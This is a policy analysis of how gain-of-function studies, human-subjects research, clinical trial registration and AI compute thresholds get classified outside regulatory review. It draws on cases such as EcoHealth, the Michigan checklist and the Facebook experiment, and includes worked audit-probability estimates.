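NIH has consistently held that the bat coronavirus experiments fell outside the special review framework. NIH (2021) told Senator Charles Grassley in May of that year that it had never approved gain-of-function research that would have made coronaviruses more transmissible or lethal for humans. Becerra (2022), writing as health secretary, explained that NIH placed the experiments outside the framework because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people, and because NIH did not reasonably anticipate that the experiments would make them more transmissible or virulent in humans. He added that a virus may bind to a human receptor in a laboratory test without being able to infect a person. Other defenders of the decision argue that the hybrid viruses gained no new function, because the original virus could already infect human cells.

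Critics answer that the 2014 pause covered SARS and MERS viruses and its criteria concerned effects in mammals, so a lack of human infections was irrelevant. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University professor who opposes this kind of research, told U.S. Right to Know that the phrase "technically not covered" was a "deliberate misrepresentation" of the pause. Steve Massey, a bioinformatics professor at the University of Puerto Rico, argued that officials should have examined the hybrids before anyone built them.

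The scope of the pause depends on whether "SARS viruses" includes close relatives of SARS, which the wording left open. The framework has a similar ambiguity. NIH's first reason concerns the virus the researchers started with, but an enhanced pathogen is defined by the virus that results. A virus that has never infected anyone could still become dangerous after enhancement. The 2024 successor policy closed this gap by covering enhanced pathogens "regardless of" the agent they came from.

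NIH's second reason is harder to assess. The fact that the mice got sicker does not prove that officials should have expected this in 2016. The stopping condition shows that they thought faster growth was possible, but a possible result is not necessarily a "reasonably anticipated" one, and no rule defined how likely a result had to be to qualify.

On this evidence, this was mainly a case of a funder judging its own grant under a vague rule. NIAID's officials raised the question themselves, put their reasons in writing and set a limit on the work, which suggests they were trying to apply the rule honestly. But they relied heavily on the grantee's account, and nobody outside NIH tested it. The emails show that the officials had few doubts and did not look very hard. To support Ebright's charge, the emails would have to show that officials believed the pause applied and wrote the opposite.

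EcoHealth's letter was selective and argued for the answer that suited EcoHealth. This does not prove that EcoHealth described the work falsely to escape the pause, particularly since the letter disclosed that the hybrids already existed. NIH says EcoHealth broke a condition of the grant by failing to give immediate notice, but that happened years after NIAID had classified the work.

NIAID handled a later EcoHealth grant similarly. On 30 April 2020, its staff noticed a possible reference to enhanced pandemic pathogens in an application. They questioned EcoHealth, received an answer on 5 May and decided on 7 May that the work was outside the framework, without sending the case to NIAID's own committee. They again added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work and report certain results. The inspector general recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the instruction to err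 on the side of inclusion.

### Boston University and the source of the money

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a study of a hybrid of two SARS-CoV-2 strains. NIAID had given grants to the laboratory, and NIAID officials said they had first learned of the experiments from the press. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to notify NIAID in advance. It said NIAID's money had only helped develop tools used in the research, and that the university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work.

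The study could fall outside all three sets of federal rules that might have applied. The P3CO framework covered only research proposed to HHS for funding. A separate policy on research open to misuse applied to any institution with federal life-science funding, whoever paid for the particular experiment, but only if the work involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, which did not include SARS-CoV-2. The select agent rules bind both private and public laboratories, but they too cover only what is on a list. In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the select agent programme, had added certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the older SARS virus. GAO explains that the Boston hybrid was not covered because both its parents were strains of SARS-CoV-2.

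The CDC kept the entry narrow because listing SARS-CoV-2 itself would have required laboratories to report every time they identified it in a patient's sample, and would have restricted vaccine and drug research to registered laboratories. The law allowed exemptions for no more than 60 days, and the pandemic had already lasted far longer. The CDC added the hybrids on its list only after an official at one institution voluntarily told it about planned experiments.

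There is no good evidence that Boston University arranged the funding to avoid review. The rules depended on who paid for the research, and the university's position is a plausible reading of them. Whatever its motives, the dispute exposed a gap in those rules. Evidence of avoidance would have to come from the laboratory's accounts and planning emails, such as a decision to move the experiment off a federal grant after someone had asked about P3CO. Without such records, it seems more likely that the university interpreted the rules honestly. NIAID could not have judged the project in advance if nobody had told it about the experiments.

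The hybrid's danger did not depend on which account paid for it. A consulting firm cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. White House officials could not tell GAO how much of the work on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded.

### The case against a broader definition

Many scientists object that widening the definition to cover these cases would also bring ordinary virology under special review. Viruses gain and lose abilities whenever they mutate, and researchers often change them on purpose to find out how they cause disease or to make vaccines. The Congressional Research Service warns that a broad ban could also disrupt work on bioenergy and on cleaning up pollution. It adds that researchers might move to countries with looser rules, or to private companies that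 federal policy doesn't cover.

In its 2026 review, GAO defined "gain-of-function research of concern" as any work that changes a microorganism's traits in a way that could increase the risk of human illness or death. That definition included experiments on a self-spreading vaccine meant to eliminate Ebola in African wildlife, although GAO noted that the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to pass from animals to people.

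The objection is stronger against a ban than against a brief screening. Under the 2014 pause, a wider definition would have cut off funding for every extra project it covered, harmless or not. If projects faced only a short review by someone outside the funding institute, harmless ones would lose some time, and their researchers would have less reason to argue that the rule did not apply. A narrow definition also has drawbacks, since researchers can interpret it so that risky work continues outside the policy.

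Jeffery Taubenberger, then NIAID's acting director, said in 2025 that "very reasonable, very well-informed people could fall on opposite sides of the line". When a case is that close, the outcome may depend mostly on who makes the first decision. For the EcoHealth grant, that was the institute funding the work.

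## How do newer biosafety rules check a claim to be outside review?

The EcoHealth grant avoided special review because the institute that funded it judged that the rules did not apply. Under newer US rules, the researcher makes that judgement first, in writing, and the researcher's employer, the funder and an outside body can then check it. A signed statement that a project falls outside a regulated category is officially called a negative attestation. The government was still setting up the system in early December 2026, so it has no results yet.

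### The 2025 pause and the search for projects

In May 2024 the U.S. government published a policy to replace P3CO. The University of Utah (2025) told its researchers that the policy had two categories. The first covered work with listed agents and toxins. The second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and still depended on what a project was "reasonably anticipated" to involve.

The policy did not take effect as planned. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it was due to start on 6 May 2025, but an executive order the day before required the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. This left it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

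The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A project met this definition if it could have significant consequences for society and sought or achieved any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. On 18 June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave grantees until 30 June to review their own projects and report any that met the definition but that NIH had missed. It allowed no requests for exceptions. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* told investigators there was no clear guidance on how to show that their work fell outside the definition. It suggested that they ask the NIH officer in charge of the grant and, if the officer wanted a formal answer, write a justification for the university to endorse.

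NIH reviewed about 71,000 grants, suspended 40 projects and flagged another 172 for possible suspension or termination. These figures come from a leaked list and from staff who spoke anonymously to *Science* and the *Washington Post*. The 40 suspended projects are about 0.06% of the grants reviewed, as Wain-Hobson points out in *An abundance of caution*, a commentary for the campaign group Biosafety Now.

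The choice of projects was disputed. The *Washington Post* reported that Trump administration officials had overridden NIH's career scientists. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that about half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis and some concerned antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Critics of the suspensions said that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Wain-Hobson replied that the possible result of an experiment matters more than the type of microbe or how routine the methods are. That is a fair reading of the seven outcomes, but the definition also required significant consequences for society, which gives the critics' point about tuberculosis some force. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the project files.

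### The 2026 policy, step by step

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came more than ten months late and replaced the 2024 policy and the older frameworks, including P3CO. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of research. The policy covers any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a person, an animal or a plant, and some that can only spoil food or damage equipment.

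Dangerous gain-of-function research now means work with such an agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The 2025 order had no wording about substantial risk, so the new definition more clearly covers a scientist who doesn't want a dangerous result but may well get one. Federal agencies cannot fund this research. They can fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes, but only after a review to make sure it stays outside the ban.

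Under P3CO, HHS could approve a project that met the definition. A researcher whose project may instead fall under an outright ban has more reason to describe it as harmless.

The policy defines how likely a bad result has to be, which HHS never did for P3CO. Research counts as having the potential for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it is technically possible and highly unlikely. A project with a 20% chance of producing a pandemic pathogen would almost certainly need review.

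Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, decides whether the work meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. If it may meet one, the investigator writes an initial analysis of risks and benefits with a committee at the institution. The committee must have at least five expert members with no conflict of interest. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the investigator and committee also write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiments outside the ban.

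A designated official at the institution then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and truthful. The institution also attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the investigator has classified it correctly.

Next, staff at the funding agency read the attestations for the proposals they are considering and look for risky projects that investigators failed to declare. They send potential dangerous gain-of-function research to a single government-wide review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations. The agency still makes the final funding decision.

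The policy calls this body an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. Reason (2025) reported that putting oversight fully outside the departments that fund the research would require Congress to act. Unlike the HHS group under P3CO, the body can examine projects nobody has referred to it. Each year it "may randomly review and audit up to 25% of all negative attestations", so it could audit none and still comply.

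It is also unclear which attestations the body will receive. The policy directs agencies to send it all positive and negative attestations "on all potential DGOF [dangerous gain-of-function] research" and on certain international proposals under consideration for funding. If agencies take this to mean only projects that someone has already identified as risky, the audit will miss projects whose risks nobody noticed.

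Once work begins, the investigator must keep checking it against the definitions. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. EcoHealth's grant had no 24-hour deadline.

### Penalties for a wrong answer

Under the policy, every award should include a statement that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, says that institutions' certifications could expose them to claims under the act. Private whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf, so a technician who knows what a laboratory is doing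 could expose a false attestation that no auditor had selected for review.

Agencies can also withdraw current funding and bar an offender from federal life-science money for up to five years. They may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own, which gives universities a strong reason to check what their scientists sign.

The policy sets the same five-year maximum for these penalties whether someone deliberately makes a false negative attestation or fails to recognise and report dangerous research that nobody planned. Agencies may well be more lenient towards honest mistakes, but the policy doesn't require them to be.

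### Delays in setting up the system

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 (90 days) to set up the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. No agency appears to have announced the review body by early December.

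The delay matters most to scientists whose projects officials have already flagged, because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps those projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist.

NIH is also revising its general laboratory safety rules, which currently apply to institutions that work with genetically engineered material. In August NIH (2026) proposed extending them to natural disease agents and toxins. Each institution would have to assure NIH in writing that it will comply, and NIH would approve each assurance for four years at a time. The comment period closed in October, and NIH has not yet issued a final version.

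### What a random audit can catch

Suppose that *k* mislabelled projects are among the negative attestations, and auditors open a random quarter of the files. Each mislabelled project has a 75% chance of being left out, so the chance that all of them are left out is about 0.75<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − 0.75<sup>*k*</sup>

This assumes that auditors recognise every mislabelled project they open. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching a given project falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the formula becomes 1 − 0.875<sup>*k*</sup>.

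| Mislabelled projects | Chance of catching at least one, if auditors recognise all they open | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 13% |
| 2 | 44% | 23% |
| 5 | 76% | 49% |
| 10 | 94% | 74% |

The figures in the last column hold only if auditors' mistakes are unrelated. If one laboratory described five projects in the same misleading way, auditors might spot the problem in all of them or in none. If those two outcomes were equally likely, the figure for five projects would be half of 76%, or 38%.

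A full 25% audit would therefore be fairly good at showing whether any mislabelling happens, but it would miss most of the mislabelled projects. If there were ten such projects and auditors recognised half of those they checked, the audit would catch one or two on average.

For a single laboratory, the audit is mainly a deterrent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory receives $1 million a year in federal money, so a five-year ban would cost it $5 million. A 12.5% chance of being caught makes the expected loss $625,000. Few laboratories would risk that to avoid 90 days of review, though some might if an honest answer meant losing a much larger project.

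The actual audit rate could be far lower than 25%. Every federal life-science proposal needs an attestation. Nobody has published a total, but NIH's review of 71,000 grants gives a rough idea of the scale. Auditing a quarter of that number, at four hours per file, would take about 40 full-time auditors. If the review body audited only 2%, its chance of catching at least one of five mislabelled projects would be about 10%, or 5% if auditors recognised only half of those they audited. The laboratory's expected loss would fall to $50,000.

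Most of the files would also be harmless. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) discusses a review by Godbold and colleagues, which found that only 15 of roughly 20,000 papers with "gain of function" in their title or abstract described experiments that met the federal criteria. It adds that most dangerous research doesn't use the phrase, so a keyword search would miss it. Auditors could find more of it with the same number of audits by sampling more heavily from projects that involve pathogens. If 5,000 of the 71,000 grants involved pathogens, a 2% audit rate would allow 1,420 audits, enough to cover 28% of those grants if all the audits went to them.

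Whether auditors recognise a mislabelled project depends on what they are allowed to read. The policy doesn't specify this, although it requires institutions to keep the records needed to show compliance. An auditor who sees only the proposal and the attestation can spot a poor judgement about a described experiment, but not an experiment that the investigator left out. Laboratory notebooks and earlier drafts would be more useful for finding such omissions.

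Clearer criteria would help too. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective, defined criteria that both human experts and AI systems could apply. An AI system could in principle read every attestation and pass the doubtful ones to a person. But applicants can word their proposals to fit precise criteria.

### Work that the policy leaves out

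The ban applies only to federal money, but an institution that receives federal life-science funding must also look for dangerous work that it pays for in other ways and report it once a year to its main federal funder. If this rule had applied in 2022, and if the Boston University hybrid virus met the definition, the university would have had to report the experiments, possibly after they were over, but the rule would not have stopped them.

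The policy does not bind institutions with no federal funding. The U.S. government only encourages them to set up similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal money later. According to the policy, a complete ban would need new legislation, and privately funded research is left to a working group. The policy also has no aggregation rule, which would add related organisations together before comparing them with a threshold. A company could apparently keep its federal grants in one legal entity and its riskier work in another. The separate select agent rules remain in force.

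The policy also doesn't ban purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign institution or person of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The exemption makes sense for ordinary modelling, which carries no risk of infection, but a project that separates design from laboratory work could produce a dangerous design before anyone has to review it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

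Other biosafety rules depend on quantities or purchases, and also need aggregation rules. A limit on how much of a toxin each laboratory may hold controls the overall amount only if someone adds up what related holders have. Screening of DNA orders has a similar weakness if each supplier sees only its own orders, so regulators need records they can combine across suppliers. According to Harvard Medical School, from July 2027 NIH will require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that follow the national screening policy and to keep records of those purchases. Order screening is also moving from checking lists to assessing what a sequence does. Less than two weeks before the new standard was due to take effect, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance.

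### Vague terms and over-reporting

In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, presents the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces complex and subjective ones. Some supporters of stricter rules are less confident. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes one longtime supporter, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, as saying that agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

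The text supports him. It doesn't define "substantial risk" or give a figure for a "non-trivial" likelihood. Its examples of significant negative consequences are as different as a surge in hospital admissions and trade losses in agriculture. Under a footnote, researchers should weigh the possible benefit to new medicines against the harm, so a scientist who is optimistic about a future vaccine might honestly conclude that a project falls outside the definition. An auditor could disagree but would struggle to prove that the attestation was false.

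Other scientists worry more about the restrictive end of Lipsitch's range. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. UCLA (2026) warned its researchers that the policy, as issued, applies to all biological agents used in the life sciences.

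Broad wording and heavy penalties can lead people to declare harmless work to be safe. The pressure to do this probably comes more from institutions than from individual scientists. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 2% chance that officials would classify a project as dangerous, and a 12.5% chance that they would find it if so. The combined chance is 0.25%. If the laboratory could lose $5 million, its expected loss is $12,500, which may be less than the cost of waiting for a review. A university that receives $200 million a year in federal life-science funding could in theory lose $1 billion over five years, an expected loss of $2.5 million. It seems unlikely that an agency would bar a whole university over one doubtful judgement, but the university's lawyers may not want to rely on that.

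Over-reporting is still a prediction, since investigators have not yet begun to file attestations under the new system. If it happens, the reviewers who are supposed to audit negative attestations will also have to spend time on harmless projects. The review body's annual reports should show part of the problem by listing its recommendations, but they won't include studies that scientists decided not to propose.

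## How does other research come to be classified outside ethics review or registration?

As with research on pathogens, whether research on people needs review depends on a definition, and the people running a project are usually the first to apply it.

The main US rule on research with human subjects is called the Common Rule because many federal departments share it. According to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), it applies to such research when a participating department conducts, funds or regulates it. Unless an exemption applies, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve the work before it starts. Participants must normally give informed consent.

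### The word "generalizable"

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", so whether a project counts as research depends on its purpose and not on its risk. Suppose two hospitals start reminding nurses to wash their hands, and each hospital counts infections before and after. One wants to know whether its own wards have improved, and the other whether reminders work in hospitals generally. The patients face the same risk, but only the second hospital is doing research. The first is doing what hospitals call quality improvement.

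Many projects aim both to improve care and to gather scientific evidence. According to HHS guidance, most quality improvement is not research, but a project can be both, for example if a hospital introduces an untested treatment partly to gather scientific evidence about how well it works.

The Common Rule doesn't define "generalizable". HHS proposed a definition for its medical privacy rule but dropped it from the final version, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. The definition covered health knowledge that can be applied to people outside the population an organisation serves. Universities interpret the term in their own ways. Under Northeastern University's *Investigator Manual*, any plan to share the results, even on a conference poster, counts as contributing to generalizable knowledge. Under the HHS guidance, a plan to publish doesn't make a project research,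 and a project can be research even if nobody means to publish it. Two universities could therefore classify the same project differently without anyone misdescribing it.

Under the University of Illinois rules, an investigator who decides to expand a local improvement project into a research study needs board review at that point. This is sensible when the findings are a surprise, but it would also suit an investigator who had always meant to do research and wanted to collect the data before review. Only a plan written at the start could show what the investigator originally intended.

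### The Michigan checklist

The best-known dispute over this definition concerned a project led by Peter Pronovost, a professor of critical care at Johns Hopkins University. The project, which saved lives, introduced a five-step checklist in 103 intensive care units in Michigan to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters. Foubister, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, notes that Pronovost submitted the project to the Hopkins review board before it began. The board classified it as exempt. The hospitals collected their data from March 2004 to September 2005, and Pronovost and colleagues published the results in 2006.

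The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that enforces the Common Rule, investigated after a written complaint. In July 2007 it told Hopkins that the exemption did not apply (OHRP, 2007). The board had exempted the project as research on existing records, but the records did not exist when Pronovost applied, and the project tested a change in patients' care. Hopkins also argued that the Michigan hospitals had been doing quality improvement, not research, but OHRP answered that an activity can be both.

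OHRP relied mainly on the project's own documents. The application to the board contained hypotheses and mentioned human subjects in Michigan. On the cover page of the federal grant application, the project was listed as non-exempt research on human subjects. The published article described a "study intervention" and the hypotheses tested. OHRP concluded that Hopkins had carried out research without proper review or ensuring the consent of patients and staff.

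The project stopped, and the decision drew wide criticism. The physician Robert Wachter told The Hospitalist that it defied common sense to require as much patient protection for a checklist as for a new device or a potentially toxic drug. Another HHS agency had already put the study on its list of "classic" papers.

OHRP closed the case in February 2008, telling Hopkins that the hospitals were now using the checklist only to care for patients, so the project no longer needed review (OHRP, 2008). It added that the original study would probably have qualified for a waiver of consent and a quicker review, which a single board member can carry out. In a public announcement the next day, OHRP (2008) quoted its acting director as saying the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity". OHRP mainly changed its position on how much the rules required in practice, and it did not withdraw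 its finding that the original project was research.

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law, told American Medical News (2008) that OHRP may have read the law correctly and that the decision showed "profound flaws" in the whole system of review. The definition initially treated a low-risk checklist the same way as an experimental drug.

There is little sign of threshold gaming here. Pronovost sent the project to a board, described it fairly fully and later asked the board to approve changes. He also declared the research on the grant application, which someone trying to hide it would be unlikely to do. The argument that the project was quality improvement deserves less weight, because Hopkins made it in reply to a regulator and the 2003 application reads like a research proposal. The board most likely made an honest mistake about the category. Full review would have added little work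 at Hopkins itself, but OHRP expected every hospital engaged in the research to have its own approved assurance that it would follow the rules, which could have meant a lot of paperwork.

### The Facebook experiment

In another case, whether the work fell under ethics review depended on which organisation had carried it out, rather than on the kind of activity, as in the Michigan dispute. In June 2014 PNAS published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. Soon afterwards the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, questioned how Facebook had collected the data.

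For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts in their news feeds and others fewer negative ones, to see whether moods spread online. The effects were tiny. Among users shown fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by about 0.1 percentage points. The users did not know they were in an experiment, but the article reporting the experiment argued that they had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts.

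Adam Kramer of Facebook ran the experiment and analysed the data. His co-authors were Jeffrey Hancock, a Cornell professor, and Jamie Guillory, then a graduate student there. Cornell's board decided that it did not need to review the project. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) reproduces the university's explanation. Cornell said that Hancock was not "directly engaged in human research" because Facebook had conducted the research independently and he had seen only results, never user data.

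The article lists all three authors as having designed the research, while Cornell described its researchers' early role as "initial discussions". Susan Fiske, who edited the article for PNAS, wrote that the authors had told her Cornell's board had approved the study as a "pre-existing dataset", which is different from a board deciding that it has nothing to review. Fiske had chaired a review board and judged that the journal should not second-guess Cornell's.

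Verma confirmed in the notice that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. But PNAS still expected its authors to follow the rule. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Retraction Watch found the notice hard to understand, because publication seemed to require board approval, which the study didn't have.

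In The Laboratorium (2015), law professor James Grimmelmann uses the term "IRB laundering" for a regulated institution outsourcing enough work to an unregulated one to escape review and consent. The Facebook study partly fits that description, because work that a Cornell board would probably have had to review took place at a company the rule did not cover. Boston University's virus experiments similarly fell outside the federal framework because of who paid for them.

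Whether this was gaming depends on why Facebook ran the experiment. Facebook constantly tests changes to its news feed, and if it would have run this test anyway, the Cornell researchers didn't move the experiment outside the rule. It was gaming if they proposed the design and left the company to carry it out so that no ethics board would review it. The public record doesn't show which happened, though emails from before January 2012 might. *United in Big Data*, which surveyed scholars about research with companies, warns that academics may be accused of seeking such partnerships to avoid the rules, whatever their reasons.

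Grimmelmann also argued that a Maryland law extends the Common Rule to experiments by companies, according to Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal*. If he is right, fewer company experiments fall outside ethics review than Facebook and Cornell assumed, at least in Maryland.

### Which trials must register?

Registration mainly protects people who later rely on a study's results, whereas ethics review protects its participants. Researchers post their plan in a public registry before recruiting anyone, so that they cannot quietly drop a disappointing outcome. As with ethics review, which studies are covered depends on the definition used, and there are several.

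The federal registration rule, eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), covers trials of drugs and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. It exempts phase 1 drug trials, which are usually the first small safety tests in people, and small studies of whether a device is feasible. Coverage depends on what the trial's sponsor enters in a few data fields, including the type of study, its phase and its main purpose. A sponsor could avoid the rule by entering "phase 1" for a later trial, though false entries carry civil penalties. The rule also covers any trial that meets the conditions "at any point in time", so a trial that was exempt at the start can be covered later.

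In 2014, NIH adopted a much wider definition of a clinical trial for the research it funds, covering any study that assigns people to an intervention to evaluate its effect on a health-related biomedical or behavioural outcome. According to FABBS (2018), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, scientists raised few objections until 2017, when NIH added 31 worked examples, some of them basic science. BioSpace's *Why Some Scientists Hate NIH’s New Definition Of A Clinical Trial* describes the work of Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist who scans students' brains while they look at pictures of faces. She tests no treatment, but showing someone a picture could count as an intervention.

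*Science* reported that more than 3,500 people signed a petition against the change. They objected to the new application process and to registration. Scientific societies told NIH that calling basic research a clinical trial would harm rather than help transparency, according to COGR's *Meeting with Scientific Societies Regarding Basic Research with Human Subjects*. Congress delayed the new definition for such projects in 2018, according to *Genomics, Big Data, and Broad Consent*.

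NIH eventually gave way. In *Basic Experimental Studies in Humans* (2026), a notice issued in January, it kept the wording of the definition but reinterpreted a "health-related" outcome as one with the potential to advance health directly. The change applies to applications due from 25 May 2026. NIH's *Implementation of Changes for Basic Experimental Studies with Humans* (2026) shows how small the difference is on paper. Applicants answer four questions:

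1. Does the study involve people?
2. Does it assign them in advance to an intervention?
3. Is it designed to evaluate the intervention's effect on them?
4. Is that effect a health-related outcome?

A study is a clinical trial if all four answers are yes. Basic researchers used to answer yes to the last question and now answer no, which removes the duty to register and, in most cases, other requirements such as a safety monitoring plan. Ethics review still applies. The regulator made this change because it had come to consider the rule too broad, but the last answer now depends heavily on how researchers describe their aims, and someone running a borderline study has a reason to call it basic.

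Journals limit the benefit of classifying a study as exempt from registration. Many follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), and many basic studies still meet its definition of a clinical trial, according to SRAI's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026). The same study can therefore need registration under one definition but not another.

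| Study | Federal registration rule | NIH policy, if NIH funds it | ICMJE journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 trial of a new drug | Register | Register | Register |
| Phase 1 trial of a new drug | Exempt | Register | Register |
| Trial of a talking therapy for depression | Not covered | Register | Register |
| Brain scans of people looking at faces | Not covered | Not required since May 2026 | Depends on the outcome measured |

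These differences cause honest mistakes and also give researchers excuses for not registering. In *The Prospective Registration of Clinical Trial Protocols* (2026), Bressington, Suriyawong and colleagues, who edit and review for a nursing journal, list the reasons authors give, including that the study was only a pilot, had no control group, or didn't test a drug. Authors often add that their ethics committee told them registration was unnecessary. That advice may be correct under national law, but most journals still wouldn't publish the study. Bressington and colleagues don't count how often each reason comes up or how often it is sincere.

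Researchers can fail to register a trial on time through an honest mistake. *Combining alcohol interventions with tobacco addictions treatment in primary care* describes how the investigators in a trial of support for smokers who drink registered it only when they submitted a manuscript. They had first thought it was not a clinical trial because it mainly measured the behaviour of health workers, not patients. To limit the harm from registering late, they stayed unaware of the preliminary results.

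### Checking a classification

A common safeguard, used at both Hopkins and Cornell, is to have someone other than the investigator decide whether a project needs review. At Hopkins the board had a full description and still chose an exemption that didn't fit. At Cornell the decision depended on how much the researchers had done, which the board could learn mainly from the researchers themselves. The safeguard helps most when the person deciding knows the categories well and can see documents beyond the application, such as the grant proposal and any agreement with a partner company.

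Some universities also monitor projects after approval. Florida State University uses sources other than the investigator's own report to check that nothing important has changed, and Ohio State University's *Quality Improvement Program* reviews research records. These checks can catch a study that has departed from its approved plan, but they will miss a project that someone wrongly classified as outside review unless monitors also sample those decisions, as the new biosafety policy allows for negative attestations.

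Journals can impose conditions on companies that the Common Rule doesn't cover, if those companies want to publish their work. But journals act after the experiment is over, and they have no power over a company that doesn't publish its results. The Facebook study also shows the weakness of accepting an author's summary of a board's decision. If PNAS had asked for the written decision, its editors could have seen whether Cornell's board had approved the experiment or merely declined to review it.

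Comparing publications with approvals is harder to evade, because researchers who want to avoid review have a reason to call a project routine but must present it as a contribution to knowledge to get it into a good journal. OHRP compared the Michigan article with the board's forms and found the contradiction without visiting a hospital. A mismatch is only a reason to ask questions, since hospitals can legitimately publish improvement work. OHRP made its comparison only after someone complained. A board that wanted to find its own errors would have to search for publications from projects it had classified as exempt or outside review.

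## What do AI laws count when they set a compute threshold?

AI laws depend largely on a count of computing operations, whereas the rules on pathogens and human subjects depend on phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" and "generalizable". A developer still has to decide which operations to count, and the laws differ on this.

The US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more compute than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure that September in SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act also uses it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), describes the scope of Illinois's SB 315 as very similar to that of the California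 and New York laws.

The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute towards it. They also set a much lower threshold for deciding whether a model is "general-purpose", meaning it can do many different tasks competently. Of the laws in the table, only those of the EU and California are in force in December 2026.

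| Rule | Status | What is counted | Who counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | In force | More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | Developer | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | In force | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total | Developer, starting before the main training run | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity |
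| EU, modified models | In force | More than a third of the original model's training compute | The company that modifies the model | That company takes on a developer's duties for its changes |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning; also revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Developer | Transparency and incident reports; large companies also publish and follow a safety framework |
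| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The same two figures as California | Developer | Much the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Very similar to California | Developer | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill only | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, plus revenue and spending on AI | Developer | A safety framework and yearly audit for large companies |

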